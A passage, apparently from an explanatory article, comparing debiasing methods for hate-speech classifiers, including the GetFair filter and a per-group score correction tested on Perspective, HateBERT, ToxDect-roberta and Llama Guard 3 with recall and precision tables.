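| Measuring Hate Speech | Age, disability | 70.7% | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Most of the differences were small, but the miss rates for women and Black people still differed considerably. In the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, the "groups" are whole categories such as religion and sexuality, so similar error rates for those two do not show whether GetFair treats Muslims and Christians alike.

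The five other debiasing methods in the comparison were between 43% and 71% accurate on the Jigsaw data. One of them had almost equal error rates for religion and sexuality, but that was of little use because it was right only 50% of the time. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary BERT classifier, so it is unclear how much accuracy is lost by using GetFair's own filter.

GetFair also requires a label for the group each post targets before it can select a filter. Chen and colleagues used human annotations for this, but a deployed system would need a separate program to identify the target.

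### Correcting the scores

The last option leaves the classifier unchanged and adjusts its output. Jin and colleagues took the average difference they had measured for each group on HateCheck's templates and subtracted it from the scores of new texts about that group. If a classifier scored sentences about Muslims 0.13 too high on average, a text about Muslims with a score of 0.65 would get 0.52. They tested the correction on GPT-HateCheck, and the table shows the results for Perspective.

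| Target | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Disabled people | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Immigrants | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Trans people | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Muslims | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gay people | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Black people | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

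The difference between the highest and lowest recall fell from 42 to 25 points, and average F1 rose from 0.84 to 0.88. That is a good result for such a simple correction, but recall fell for some groups. Perspective missed 3% of hateful texts about Black people before the correction and 16% after it. An operator could recover some of that recall by lowering the threshold for everyone, but this would produce more false positives.

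HateBERT improved similarly, with recall for disabled people rising from 0.61 to 0.73 and recall for Black people falling from 0.86 to 0.79. ToxDect-roberta and both versions of Llama Guard 3 barely changed, because most of their scores are close to 0 or 1. ToxDect-roberta scored sentences about Black people 0.339 too high on average, but subtracting this from a score of 0.99 leaves 0.65, which is still above the threshold.

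For an embedding-based classifier, subtracting the offset from the logit makes more sense than correcting the probability, because a constant offset then cancels exactly. The same offset changes probabilities near 0.5 more than those near 0 or 1, so no single correction to the probabilities fits every sentence.

Subtracting a fixed amount cannot remove a gap that changes with the rest of the sentence, on either scale. In Cheremetiev and colleagues' results, the logit gap between Muslims and white people is 0.63 for "are stupid" and 0.10 for "are superior", an average of about 0.37. Subtracting that average would leave a gap of about 0.27 for "are stupid" and create an equal gap in the opposite direction for "are superior".

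Subtracting an offset from the logits of texts about a group has the same effect as raising the threshold for those texts. The operator therefore has to identify the target of every text and decide what to do when a text attacks two groups with different offsets. A reply such as "I can't stand them" does not name its target, so the operator cannot tell from the text alone which offset to subtract.
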